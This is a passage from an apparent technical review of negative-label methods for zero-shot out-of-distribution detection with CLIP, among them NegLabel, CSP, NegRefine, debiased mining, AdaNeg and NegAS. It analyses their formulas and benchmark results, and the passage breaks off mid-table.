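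The numerator adds up the terms for all the ID names, whereas MCM uses only the highest one. Without negative labels this sum would be useless, since it would equal the denominator and every image would score 1. Summing helps because CLIP often confuses similar classes. If the probability is split between "husky" and "malamute", the sum stays high because both are ID names. For example, CLIP classifies an ImageNet photograph of a husky in a shark costume as a great white shark. This is the wrong class but still an ID class, so NegLabel can accept the image.

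Summing over the ID names in the numerator has little measured benefit over using only the best one. In a test without the grouping step, the sum gave an AUROC of 93.76% and an FPR95 of 28.19%, while the best name alone gave a slightly worse AUROC of 93.46% and a slightly better FPR95 of 27.48%. Most of NegLabel's advantage over MCM must therefore come from something other than the sum.

NegLabel adds little computation. Mining takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and CLIP encodes the chosen words once. Each new image needs 10,000 more dot products, which take about a millisecond. The negative labels affect only the score, so the classifier assigns the same ID class as before.

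### Averaging over groups

A longer list of negative labels is more likely to contain one that matches an ID image by accident. To reduce this effect, Jiang and colleagues divide the 10,000 labels into 100 groups of 100. They compute a separate score for each group, using all the ID names each time, and average the 100 scores.

Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.30 with its correct name, 0.30 with one negative label and 0.10 with everything else. With all the labels in one softmax, that negative label takes half the probability and the score is 0.5. With the negative labels split into 100 groups, only the group containing that label scores 0.5. The other 99 score almost 1, so the average is 0.995.

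The same arithmetic limits the effect of correct matches. Suppose an outlier has a similarity of 0.30 to one negative label, 0.22 to its nearest ID name and 0.10 to everything else. In a single softmax its score is 0.0003, and the detector easily rejects it. With 100 groups, 99 contain no negative label that fits the image better than the ID name, so the average score is 0.99. Grouping therefore works only if outliers match negative labels in many groups.

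Grouping the negative labels lowered average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%, with an improvement on all four outlier sets. Dividing the labels into anywhere from 50 to 1,000 groups made little difference, with FPR95 between 25.4% and 25.9%. Averaging over more groups lowered FPR95 from 36.58% with a single group of 100 labels to 27.48% with ten groups and 25.67% with fifty. When the 10,000 words were chosen at random from WordNet, grouping made almost no difference (34.82% without it and 34.69% with it).

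### The counting argument for more labels

Jiang and colleagues use a simplified model to support using many negative labels. In this model, an image matches a negative label if their similarity exceeds a cut-off. An ID image matches each label with probability p₁, and an outlier matches each with a higher probability p₂. The matches are independent, and the detector counts them and accepts images with few matches.

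With M labels, the count follows a binomial distribution with mean Mp and variance Mp(1 − p). When M is large, this is close to a normal distribution. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector has to accept every image with at most t matches, where

$$t=Mp_1+1.645\sqrt{Mp_1(1-p_1)}$$

FPR95 is the share of outliers with no more than t matches. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

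$$\text{FPR95}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-Mp_2}{\sqrt{Mp_2(1-p_2)}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}-\sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

M appears only in the term −√M(p₂ − p₁), so FPR95 falls as M grows. The distance between the two average counts grows in proportion to M, but the spread around each average grows only in proportion to √M. A larger gap between p₂ and p₁ also lowers FPR95, which is a reason for mining.

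Suppose that p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15. With 100 labels, ID images average 10 matches with a standard deviation of 3, so t is 14.9. Outliers average 15 matches, and FPR95, the share of them that falls below t, is about 49%. With 1,000 labels, ID images average 100 matches and t is 115.6. Outliers average 150 with a standard deviation of 11.3, so t is about three standard deviations below their average, and FPR95 falls to about 0.1%.

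At 10,000 labels, the formula gives an FPR95 of nearly zero, but NegLabel's actual FPR95 was 25.40%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't hold for an unlimited number of labels. New labels increasingly overlap in meaning with old ones, so their matches are not independent. An image that matches "fern" will probably match "bracken" too.

Even slight dependence between labels changes the result substantially. If every pair of labels has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the count becomes Mp(1 − p)[1 + 0.01(M − 1)]. No number of such labels can do better than 100 independent ones, and in the example FPR95 never falls below about 49%. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version in which each label has its own match probability, but it still requires independence.

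Dependence explains why adding more labels eventually stops helping, but not why performance then gets worse. For performance to get worse, p₁ has to reach p₂. NegMining adds the words farthest from the ID names first, so later words are closer to those names and more likely to match ID images. If ID images match the new words more often than outliers do, adding them raises FPR95.

The model also treats all outliers alike. Jiang and colleagues tested the count of matching negative labels as a detector, with a similarity cut-off of 0.25. Its AUROC averaged 78.12%, with 98.97% on iNaturalist but only 62.04% on Places. The iNaturalist photographs of plants match many more negative labels than ID images do, while the photographs in Places match only slightly more. Jiang and colleagues present the average as support for their analysis. It supports the claim that outliers match more negative labels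 on average, but detection was near-perfect, as the formula predicts, only for plants.

*A Close Look at Negative Label Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* offers a different theory, in which the score behaves as if the true outlier names came from the worst plausible variation on the list of negative labels. This is why the list doesn't have to match the real outliers closely. But it also makes the score sensitive to false negative labels, since the worst case gives the most weight to whichever label fits the image best.

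### Mined words and random words

Jiang and colleagues varied the number of labels and also replaced the mined words with random ones from WordNet. The results for random words are averages over ten runs.

| Number of labels | AUROC, mined | AUROC, random | FPR95, mined | FPR95, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 90.27% | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 90.80% | 46.20% | 40.97% |
| 1,000 | 91.60% | 91.67% | 36.14% | 35.69% |
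| 2,000 | 93.01% | 91.84% | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 93.93% | 92.01% | 26.63% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 92.01% | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 93.85% | 92.09% | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 92.16% | 31.67% | 34.03% |

Mined words perform best with 10,000 labels and get worse beyond that, as expected when the counting model's assumptions fail. At 50,000 labels, mining has rejected only a minority of the dictionary, and the result is close to that of random words, which level off near 92% after the first few thousand.

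The 100 farthest words are almost useless. According to Jiang and colleagues, these words are far from everything, including outliers, so no image matches them. A negative label has to be far from the ID classes but close to something people photograph. A single group of 100 labels taken from across the top 10,000 gave an AUROC of 92.20%, which fits this explanation.

Still, the change between 100 and 200 labels is suspiciously abrupt. On iNaturalist, AUROC jumps from 53.18% to 99.23%. With 100 labels, AUROC is also nearly the same on all four outlier sets, between 53.04% and 53.34%, although it varies widely among them in every other test. Rounding may be part of the cause. An image with a similarity of 0.30 to an ID name and 0.10 to each of 100 negative labels scores only 0.0000002 below 1. At limited precision, many such scores could round to the same value, and AUROC would then be close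 to 50% even if the exact scores differed.

The table's results at 10,000 labels also separate the effect of mining from that of having many words. MCM's FPR95 was 43.93%. Adding 10,000 random words lowered it to 34.69%, and choosing the words by distance lowered it to 25.40%. About half of the improvement therefore came from a large vocabulary and the new score, without any selection.

### Results on the usual test

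The average hides large differences between the four outlier sets.

| Outlier set | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, 10,000 random words | FPR95, NegLabel | AUROC, NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 9.11% | 1.91% | 99.49% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 28.67% | 20.53% | 95.49% |
| Places | 46.20% | 45.10% | 35.59% | 91.64% |
| Textures | 58.50% | 55.87% | 43.56% | 90.22% |
| Average | 43.93% | 34.69% | 25.40% | 94.21% |

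Jiang and colleagues attribute the spread to the content of the datasets. ImageNet-1k consists largely of animals, food and objects, while iNaturalist consists of plants, so their class names have little in common. Pictures in SUN and Places often show several things besides the labelled scene, and some of these resemble ID classes. This explanation doesn't cover Textures, the hardest set. The EOE experiments showed that CLIP can recognise textures when given the right words, so the mined list may lack suitable texture words, or the other labels may outweigh them.

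WordNet probably contributes to the iNaturalist result because it contains many botanical names. The mined labels that Xu and colleagues print include plant names such as the fern genus above, "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin". NegLabel's FPR95 of 1.91% is already close to the 1.47% that Jiang and colleagues measured with the true names of the iNaturalist classes. The mined labels may include names very close to the right ones, which is fine for an application that involves many plants but makes iNaturalist a poor guide to other outliers. The iNaturalist result accounts for about 40% of the average improvement over MCM. On the other three datasets, NegLabel's FPR95 averages 33.2%.

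Jiang and colleagues think it is fair for the word list to contain the outliers' own names, provided the list is large and general. They compare this to CLIP's classification, which researchers call zero-shot although CLIP may have been trained on similar images. They add that developers who know some likely outliers can put those names on the list by hand. The fairness argument is stronger for NegLabel than for EOE, because nobody wrote WordNet with the test sets in mind and NegMining doesn't use the outliers. A general dictionary is also available to any user, but its coverage is uneven, so good results on plants don't guarantee good results on machine parts, for example.

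These results were strong for 2024. Jiang and colleagues compared NegLabel with eight conventional detectors applied to a CLIP model whose last two image-encoder blocks were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The best of these detectors had an average FPR95 of 37.93%. The team also built an improved version of ZOC for ImageNet-1k, in which the multimodal model LLaVA described each image and ChatGPT removed words similar to the ID names, but its FPR95 was still 85.19%. CLIPN came closest to NegLabel among the zero-shot methods they compared, at 31.10%.

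EOE's average FPR95 was also higher than NegLabel's. Its 500 guessed names did better than NegLabel's 10,000 words on Places but much worse on Textures. A short list of visually similar things can evidently work better than a long general one for some outliers.

### Other images of the ID classes, and closer outliers

A deployed classifier will also receive drawings, unusual photographs and other versions of its classes, and it should accept them. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ordinary ImageNet images with four other collections. They kept the same four outlier sets, and the table gives the average FPR95.

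| ID images | Content | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 classes | 70.13% | 27.42% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that ResNet-50 networks misclassify | 80.88% | 43.23% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 classes | 76.72% | 20.63% |
| ImageNetV2 | a newer set of test images for ImageNet | 55.61% | 29.77% |

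NegLabel loses only two points when sketches replace photographs, while MCM loses 26 and EOE is in between. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the sum in the numerator. CLIP confuses more ID classes with each other when the images are unusual, which lowers the largest probability but not the total over all ID names. This is plausible, but they compared the sum directly with the single best name only on ordinary images, where the choice made little difference. The negative labels may explain more of the difference, because a drawing of a dog can match "dog" poorly and still match it far better than it matches ten thousand unrelated words.

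The outliers in these tests are still ordinary pictures of plants, scenes and textures. The tests therefore show that NegLabel keeps accepting ID classes in an unusual style, but they don't measure how well it rejects a sketch of something unknown.

NegLabel also improved on MCM when the outliers were other ImageNet classes. With ten ID classes and twenty similar outlier classes, FPR95 fell from 6.00% to 5.10%, and with the roles reversed it fell from 13.04% to 4.60%. In a harder test with 100 ID classes and ten outlier classes, NegLabel still had an FPR95 of 40.20%, compared with 60.00% for MCM.

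A word for a close relative of an ID class is also close to the ID name, so NegMining, which selects labels by distance, tends to reject the label that would identify such an outlier. Rozumnyi and colleagues use this problem to explain why WordNet labels do less well on their difficult images than names generated separately for each ID class.

### Other word lists and other wording

Jiang and colleagues repeated the mining with other sources of words, taking 70,000 random entries from each and keeping the 10,000 farthest.

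| Source | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| English nouns and adjectives from a list of 370,000 words | 92.84% | 30.59% |
| English Wikipedia titles | 88.16% | 47.78% |
| French Wikipedia titles | 88.46% | 54.65% |

The Wikipedia results don't support their conclusion that the method is robust across word lists and even languages. Both Wikipedia lists give a lower AUROC and a higher FPR95 than MCM, which uses no negative labels. With the English titles, the method accepts 86.68% of the outliers in Textures as ID. Many Wikipedia titles name particular people, places and events, so they describe ordinary photographs poorly. WordNet has a milder version of the same problem. *NegRefine* (2025) traced some of NegLabel's errors to proper nouns and to subcategories of ID classes.

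The wording around each label matters just as much and affects both the mining and the score. NegLabel puts "The nice" before every ID name and every negative label, instead of CLIP's familiar "A photo of a". The table shows FPR95 for three wordings, and its last column gives AUROC averaged over the four outlier sets.

| Wording | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
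| "A photo of a" + label | 1.74% | 26.35% | 46.92% | 72.11% | 36.78% | 91.34% |
| the label alone | 1.91% | 19.32% | 32.79% | 59.34% | 28.34% | 93.65% |
| "The nice" + label | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% | 94.21% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that neutral words such as "a photo of a" make all the texts more alike, which makes it harder to tell which labels are far from the ID names. They also suggest that outliers match texts with positive words less well. "A good photo of a" improved on "A photo of a", while "A dark photo of a" raised FPR95 to 54.00%. But the prompt with "nice" beat the label alone only on Textures. The label alone did better on SUN and Places, and the two were equal on iNaturalist.

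NegLabel's gain over MCM also depends on the prompt wording. With "A photo of a", NegLabel's FPR95 is about seven points lower than MCM's reported 43.93%, instead of more than 18 points lower. Comparing the scoring functions alone would require the same wording for both.

### Were the settings chosen on the test sets?

Jiang and colleagues tested different choices for the number of labels, the percentile, the temperature, the number of groups, the word list and the wording on the same four outlier sets they used for the main result. The defaults performed best or very close to it. The reported 25.40% may therefore be somewhat better than a new user should expect, though this doesn't prove that they chose the defaults by looking at the test results.

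The likely size of the effect depends on the setting. The percentile and the number of groups barely change the result, and anything from 5,000 to 20,000 labels gives an FPR95 within about 1.3 points of the best. The prompt wording is a bigger concern, because "The nice" is an unusual choice and its advantage comes from a single test set. Choosing the bare label in advance would have given an FPR95 of 28.34%, still well below MCM's.

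Some evidence also suggests that the settings work with other models. With the same values, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 30.70% on a small version of CLIP and 24.81% on a large one. It had 23.63% on AltCLIP and 39.66% on ALIGN, two other models that compare images with text. These tests all used the same outliers, however, so the settings may still suit plants, scenes and textures in particular.

The later experiments by Rozumnyi and colleagues used different outliers, 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. With these, 5,000 mined labels did better than the default 10,000 for seven of the eight models they tested. The best number of labels therefore depends on the outliers, which a zero-shot user doesn't know in advance.

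## Correcting and adapting mined labels (CSP, NegRefine, AdaNeg and debiased mining)

NegLabel chooses its 10,000 words once, by their distance from the ID names, and uses the same list for every image. An outlier may match none of these words, and an ID image may match one of them better than its own class name. Later methods mostly keep the basic score, the ID names' share of the total, but change the negative labels used to compute it, and some keep changing them as test images arrive.

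### Phrases that cover more outliers (CSP)

*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) adds a "conjugated semantic pool" (CSP) of invented phrases, such as "white creature" and "communal place", to the dictionary words. On the usual ImageNet-1k test with CLIP-B/16, the method averaged 95.76% AUROC and 17.51% FPR95, compared with 94.21% and 25.40% for NegLabel.

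To argue for phrases, Chen and colleagues refine the counting model of Jiang and colleagues, in which ID images match each negative label with a fixed probability p₁ and outliers with a higher one, p₂. They instead let p₁ depend on r, the share of the word pool that NegMining keeps. They assume that p₁ rises from a low value p₀ as words closer to the ID names are added to the list, and that it reaches p₂ when the list contains the whole pool. They hold p₂ constant, reasoning that a word's distance from the ID names doesn't affect how likely outliers are to match it.

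If p₁ rises in a straight line and the pool has M words, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{FPR50}=\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{M}\;\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)\;\frac{p_2-p_0}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

FPR50 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts half of the ID images. Using it makes the algebra simpler than using FPR95. Φ is again the standard normal distribution, and σ₂ measures how much an outlier's match with a single label varies. The factor √r(1 − r) is zero at r = 0 and r = 1 and peaks at r = 1/3. Adding labels therefore improves detection at first and then worsens it, as it did in NegLabel's experiments. The lowest achievable error falls if the pool grows or if outliers match its labels more often.

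Chen and colleagues tried enlarging the pool with larger dictionaries, but detection did not consistently improve. They attribute this to obscure words and synonyms. Almost no photographs match "metaphysics" or the name of an unknown person, so such words lower p₂. "Mobile phone" and "cellphone" add little to "smartphone" because all three match the same pictures, which violates the model's assumption that matches are independent.

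CSP therefore joins each WordNet adjective to a general noun chosen at random from 14: area, creature, environment, item, landscape, object, pattern, place, scene, space, structure, thing, view and vista. The label "white creature" is close to images of white cats, white butterflies and polar bears, so it can match an animal whose own name is missing from the negative labels. NegMining then selects 15% of the enlarged pool by distance from the ID names, as before.

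Chen and colleagues tested each part of the pool separately. The table gives FPR95.

| Labels in the pool | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns only | 1.40% | 16.63% | 33.90% | 57.62% | 27.39% |
| Adjectives only | 14.00% | 31.82% | 40.23% | 40.89% | 31.74% |
| Phrases only | 13.94% | 17.58% | 32.43% | 18.74% | 20.67% |
| Nouns and adjectives, as in NegLabel | 1.51% | 16.52% | 32.00% | 47.39% | 24.36% |
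| Nouns and phrases | 1.54% | 13.82% | 29.69% | 25.78% | 17.71% |

The second and third rows use the same adjectives, and adding a general noun to each one cut the average from 31.74% to 20.67%. "Striped pattern" evidently works better with CLIP than "striped" does. Specific nouns are still necessary for plants, because "fern" identifies a picture far better than any phrase about green things. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that phrases make results slightly worse when the outliers all look alike, as the plants in iNaturalist do.

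All rows average the text vectors over several wordings, such as "a good photo of the nice". This explains why NegLabel's own mixture of words scores 24.36% here instead of 25.40%, so about one point of CSP's improvement over the published NegLabel result comes from the wording.

CSP's results may also depend on its choice of 14 nouns, which suits this test unusually well. Eight of the nouns describe places or views, and a ninth is "pattern". Two of the four outlier sets consist of scenes, and a third, Textures, consists of surface patterns. More than half of CSP's improvement over NegLabel comes from Textures alone. Chen and colleagues report that many other choices of nouns also bring significant improvements, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

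When the outliers are other ImageNet classes, how CSP compares with NegLabel depends on whose NegLabel figures are used. For 20 ID classes against ten similar ones, CSP had an FPR95 of 3.40%, while NegLabel had 11.60% in Chen and colleagues' rerun and 4.60% in Jiang and colleagues' original report. For 100 ID classes against ten, CSP's 42.40% beats the rerun's 49.40% but not the original 40.20%. CSP's clearest gain outside the usual test came on a set of bird photographs, where the outliers were landscape backgrounds, which are also scenes, and FPR95 fell from 29.16% to 12.07%.

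### Labels that describe ID images (NegRefine)

Adding labels does not correct the wrong ones. *NegRefine* gives the example of a photograph from ImageNet's class "daisy". Its CLIP similarity is 0.319 with its class name and 0.262 with "pinwheel", the next-best ID name. But the mined negative labels include "blue-eyed african daisy", with 0.348, and "african daisy", with 0.342. CLIP tends to give a specific name a higher similarity than a general one, so a subcategory can score higher than the correct class.

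At a temperature of 0.01, the exponents are 31.9 and 26.2 for the ID names and 34.8 and 34.2 for the negative labels. Dividing every term by e³⁴·⁸ leaves 0.055 for "daisy", almost nothing for "pinwheel", and 1 and 0.549 for the two African daisy subcategories. The score, which is the ID names' share of the total, is 0.055/1.604, or 0.034, so the photograph looks like a clear outlier. Deleting the two subcategories would raise the score to 0.997 if the best remaining negative label had a similarity of 0.26.

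If the detector averaged over NegLabel's 100 groups, two bad labels would not be enough to reject the photograph. They would spoil the scores of at most two groups, and the average would stay near 0.98, above the threshold of 0.91 that *NegRefine* gives for this score. But CSP did reject the photograph, which with 100 groups would require a well-matching label in at least ten of them. This is plausible for daisies, since WordNet lists many similar flowers.

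Proper nouns cause similar errors. A photograph of a beach has a similarity of 0.275 with "beach" but 0.315 with "costa rica" and 0.306 with "tobago", although it shows neither place. CLIP probably learned from beach pictures whose captions mention these places.

NegRefine starts from CSP's labels and removes both kinds with the help of a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each label, the algorithm does the following:

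1. It asks the model whether the label is a proper noun, and deletes the label if the answer is yes.
2. Otherwise, it uses CLIP's text encoder to find the ten ID names closest to the label.
3. It asks the model whether the label is a subcategory of each of these names in turn, and deletes the label at the first yes.

Asking whether each label was a proper noun removed 1,749 labels, about a fifth of the list, and asking whether it was a subcategory removed 307. WordNet has its own category hierarchy, but it places "african daisy" on the same level as "daisy" and splits the mushrooms between two branches.

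Whether a deletion is correct depends on what the user means by the class. The model classified "calendula" as a subcategory of "daisy", although many people would call that flower a marigold. Deleting the label helps a classifier that should accept anything resembling a daisy, but hurts one that should distinguish daisies from calendulas.

### Images that match both lists

Filtering cannot help when both labels are correct. In a photograph of a bee on a flower, "bee" has a similarity of 0.302 and the negative label "tickseed sunflower" has 0.319. The ID class is present, but the flower's name wins. NegRefine therefore tests whether adding the ID name improves the description. It takes the five best ID names y_i and the five best negative labels ỹ_j, joins them into 25 texts t_ij of the form "bee and tickseed sunflower", and computes

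$$S_{\text{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}+e^{s(x,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

Here s(x, t) is the similarity between the image and the text. The joint text about the bee has a similarity of 0.344, 0.025 more than the flower's name alone, so the pair gets 1/(1 + e⁻²·⁵), or 0.92. If adding the ID name did not change the similarity, the pair would get 0.5. The final score is the NegLabel score plus twice S_MM.

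*NegRefine* presents this term as a way to rescue ID images, but at the thresholds it reports, only images with original scores between 0.85 and 0.91 can benefit. The old threshold was 0.91. The new one is 2.85, and since S_MM is at most 1, an image needs an original score of at least 0.85 to pass. The term can do more to reject outliers, since even an outlier with a perfect original score of 1 fails if its S_MM is below 0.925. In one example, adding the ID name raised an outlier's similarity by only 0.0158. That gives an S_MM of 0.83 and a total of at most 2.66, so the detector rejects the image.

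*NegRefine* reports its ImageNet-1k results on a different group of outlier sets from the one Chen and colleagues used, because an earlier manual check had found ImageNet classes in more than half of a sample from Places. It keeps iNaturalist and adds three hand-checked collections: NINCO, OpenImage-O (17,632 varied photographs) and Clean (the verified outliers from a review of 12 common test sets).

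| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | Clean | NINCO | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 35.11% |
| CSP | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 34.47% |
| CSP with filtered labels | 1.28% | 24.93% | 35.37% | 65.93% | 31.88% |
| CSP with the S_MM term | 1.74% | 26.23% | 35.26% | 63.57% | 31.70% |
| NegRefine (both) | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 30.12% |

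CSP's lead over NegLabel shrinks from almost eight points on the usual test to 0.64 here, which supports the suspicion that its phrases suit scenes and textures in particular. The filter and the new score help about equally, and their benefits partly overlap. With the new score in place, removing the 307 subcategories lowered FPR95 by 0.88 points, while removing the 1,749 proper nouns lowered it by 0.61. On average, removing one subcategory therefore helped about eight times as much as removing one proper noun. Four language models gave results between 30.04% and 30.26%.

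NegRefine does not help in every setting. With ten ID classes and twenty similar OOD classes, its FPR95 was 3.89%, slightly worse than CSP's 3.30%. When the ID images were paintings, toys and other renditions, NegLabel outperformed both NegRefine and CSP.

These experiments also cast doubt on the counting model behind CSP. Under that model, a list containing the whole pool performs at chance, because ID images and outliers match its labels equally often. In *NegRefine*'s tests, CSP with the whole pool had an AUROC of 89.38%, barely below the 89.97% it had with the default 15%, and its FPR95 was lower (33.49% against 34.47%). CSP's FPR95 was lowest with 60% of the pool and NegLabel's with 30%. For outliers like these, discarding the words close to the ID names helps CSP little. The counting model includes only matches with negative labels, while the real score also includes how well the image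 fits the ID names.

### Treating the word list as a mixture (debiased mining)

NegRefine removes wrong labels one at a time. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, try to correct for them statistically, without deciding which labels are wrong. They call a word positive if its meaning is close to that of any ID name, and negative otherwise. A positive word on the list of negative labels is a false negative. They assume that the dictionary's words follow a mixture of two distributions:

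$$Q=\pi P^{+}+(1-\pi)P^{-}$$

Q is the distribution of all dictionary words, P⁺ that of positive words and P⁻ that of negative words, and π is the share of positive words, so Q = πP⁺ + (1 − π)P⁻. Nobody can sample from P⁻ directly, but rearranging the equation gives P⁻ = (Q − πP⁺)/(1 − π). The average of any quantity over negative words therefore follows from its averages over all words and over positive words. For example, if half the words are positive, and the exponential terms for an image average 10 over all words and 18 over positive words, then they average (10 − 0.5 × 18)/0.5 = 2 over negative words.

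Inserting this average into NegLabel's score gives the estimator

$$S(x)=\frac{A}{A+\dfrac{\lambda}{1-\pi}\left[\dfrac1m\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{s(x,u_j)/\tau}-\dfrac{\pi}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s(x,v_i)/\tau}\right]},\qquad A=\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}$$

The u_j are m words from the dictionary, the v_i are n positive words, and λ sets the total weight of the negative labels. Peng and colleagues set λ to the number of dictionary words used.

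The estimator requires a value for π, random words from the dictionary and random positive words, and Peng and colleagues approximate all three. They set π to 0.5 by hand, because estimating it would require labelled data. In place of random dictionary words, they use the 12,000 words whose 100 nearest neighbours are closest to them, reasoning that words in dense regions represent the dictionary best. For the positive words, they add a little random noise to the vector of each ID name.

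On the usual ImageNet-1k test, the method had an AUROC of 94.52% and an FPR95 of 22.37%, the latter three points lower than NegLabel's. It also outperformed NegLabel with two other word lists and on four altered versions of the ID images. Peng and colleagues claim a new state of the art, but their comparison leaves out CSP, which they cite and which had reached an FPR95 of 17.51% on the same test two years earlier.

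It is doubtful that the correction produces the gain. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of 512 dimensions, so a noisy copy has a cosine similarity of about 0.9997 with the original ID name. The last sum in the estimator is therefore almost equal to A. With 1,000 ID names, π = 0.5 and groups of 120 words, and with λ equal to the group size, the score in one group is approximately

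$$S(x)\approx\frac{A}{0.88A+2N}$$

where N is the sum of the exponential terms for the group's 120 words. The uncorrected score is A/(A + N). Both scores rise whenever the ratio A/N rises, so within one group they put images in nearly the same order, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on order. Averaging over 100 groups can change the order somewhat. A larger part of the gain probably comes from choosing words in dense regions, but Peng and colleagues don't test those words with the uncorrected score.

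Their choice of words also conflicts with the argument for CSP. Words with very close neighbours tend to be near-synonyms, whose matches depend on one another, and Chen and colleagues want to avoid that dependence. Either the dependence does less harm than the counting model predicts, or dense regions contain more of the words that CLIP handles well.

Peng and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimator's expected error, measured on a logarithmic scale, that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n. However, the bound contains a factor of e^(1.5/τ), which is about 10⁶⁵ at a temperature τ of 0.01, so it is far too loose to guarantee anything with 12,000 words.

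### Labels that change during testing (AdaNeg and its successors)

All the lists so far are complete before testing begins. Two classifiers with the same ID classes would therefore get the same negative labels even if one were used in a greenhouse and the other in a car park, where the outliers would differ. LAPT (2024) tunes NegLabel's prompts by training before deployment, and Peng and colleagues list its FPR95 as 23.40%. AdaNeg, which Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang published the same year, adapts during testing to address the mismatch between the mined words and the outliers that actually appear. As Peng and colleagues describe it, AdaNeg looks for likely outliers among the test images and uses them to form negative proxies, which are vectors that, like negative labels, stand for outliers.

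Two later methods also adapt the text. *ANTS* (2025) uses a multimodal language model to shape the negative text at test time. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo, which maintains a collection of negative texts and a collection of visual proxies. CoEvo uses the test images to find new negative texts, repeatedly refines the visual proxies, and adjusts how much each collection contributes to the score.

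Tang and colleagues report that CoEvo raises AUROC on ImageNet-1k by 1.33% and lowers FPR95 by 45.98% compared with strong negative-label baselines. The second figure must be a relative reduction, since NegLabel's FPR95 was 25.40%. *NegRefine* points out that AdaNeg could run on top of its filtered labels, so a better starting list can be combined with adaptation.

Adaptation has a drawback that a fixed list avoids, because the detector has no true labels for the images it learns from. Suppose a detector follows an invented rule, much simpler than a real system would use: it stores the vector of every image it rejects and uses the average of these vectors as one more negative label. If it starts with NegLabel's error rates, it initially rejects 5% of ID images and about 75% of outliers.

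| Outliers among 10,000 images | Outliers stored | ID images stored | ID share of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,730 | 250 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 746 | 450 | 38% |
| 100 | 75 | 495 | 87% |

When outliers are rare, as one would hope in a deployed system, most of the images in the memory are stored there by mistake. A stricter rule for storing images would lower the share of mistakes, but it would also leave fewer examples to learn from. A benchmark with a large share of outliers hides this problem.

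The order of the images also matters. If the first 1,000 images are all ID, the detector stores about 50 of them before it sees an outlier. These early mistakes can reinforce themselves. If the first stored image is a daisy, its vector becomes a negative label. Later daisies match it closely, so the detector rejects and stores them too. The same image can also receive different scores at different times, which makes a threshold chosen in advance less reliable.

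Adapting text reduces one of these risks because a person or a language model can check a proposed name against the ID classes, as NegRefine does with its filter questions, which isn't possible with a stored image vector. Reported gains from test-time methods are easier to trust if the researchers vary the order of the images and the share of outliers. These methods also use information from other test images, while NegLabel and CSP judge each image separately, so even a fair comparison between them involves two different settings.

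### Negative labels in object detection (NegAS)

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Because one picture can contain both ID objects and outliers, each box needs its own score. *NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) applies negative labels to YOLO-World, an object detector that compares image regions with text.

They ask a language model for things that look like the ID classes but mean something different, an idea close to EOE's. They use CLIP to compare each suggestion with the average image vectors of the ID classes and keep only the visually similar ones. From these, they select the 20 whose text vectors are farthest from those of the ID names. The ID classes are either the 20 everyday categories of the VOC dataset or the ten road-traffic categories of BDD100K.

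YOLO-World multiplies the feature vector at each image location by a weight, so that locations matching the ID names stand out:

$$a=\sigma\big(\max_j s(t_j,f)\big)$$

Here f is the feature vector at the location, t_j is the text vector of name j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. During training, NegAS adds a second branch that uses the negative labels in place of the ID names. Background areas that resemble a negative label, such as a tree branch beside a bird, then stand out. A loss on the second branch trains the detector to give every ID class a low probability in those areas. The loss covers only locations outside the annotated boxes, so it doesn't penalise the ID objects.

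This is a form of outlier exposure in which the outliers are parts of the training images. Training adjusts only a few prompt vectors. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues drop the second branch but keep the negative labels for the score, which is the highest ID-name probability minus the highest negative-label probability.

The score doesn't use a softmax because YOLO-World gives each name its own sigmoid probability, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. With VOC as the ID data, plain YOLO-World had an FPR95 of 21.3% on outliers from MS-COCO. Using the MCM score raised this to 32.3%, while NegLabel's score lowered it to 18.2% and the difference of probabilities lowered it to 13.5%.

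The next table separates the two parts of NegAS. All versions use learned prompts. The outliers come from MS-COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection, with the categories that overlap with the ID classes removed.

| Version | VOC, MS-COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, MS-COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 13.9% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 15.1% |
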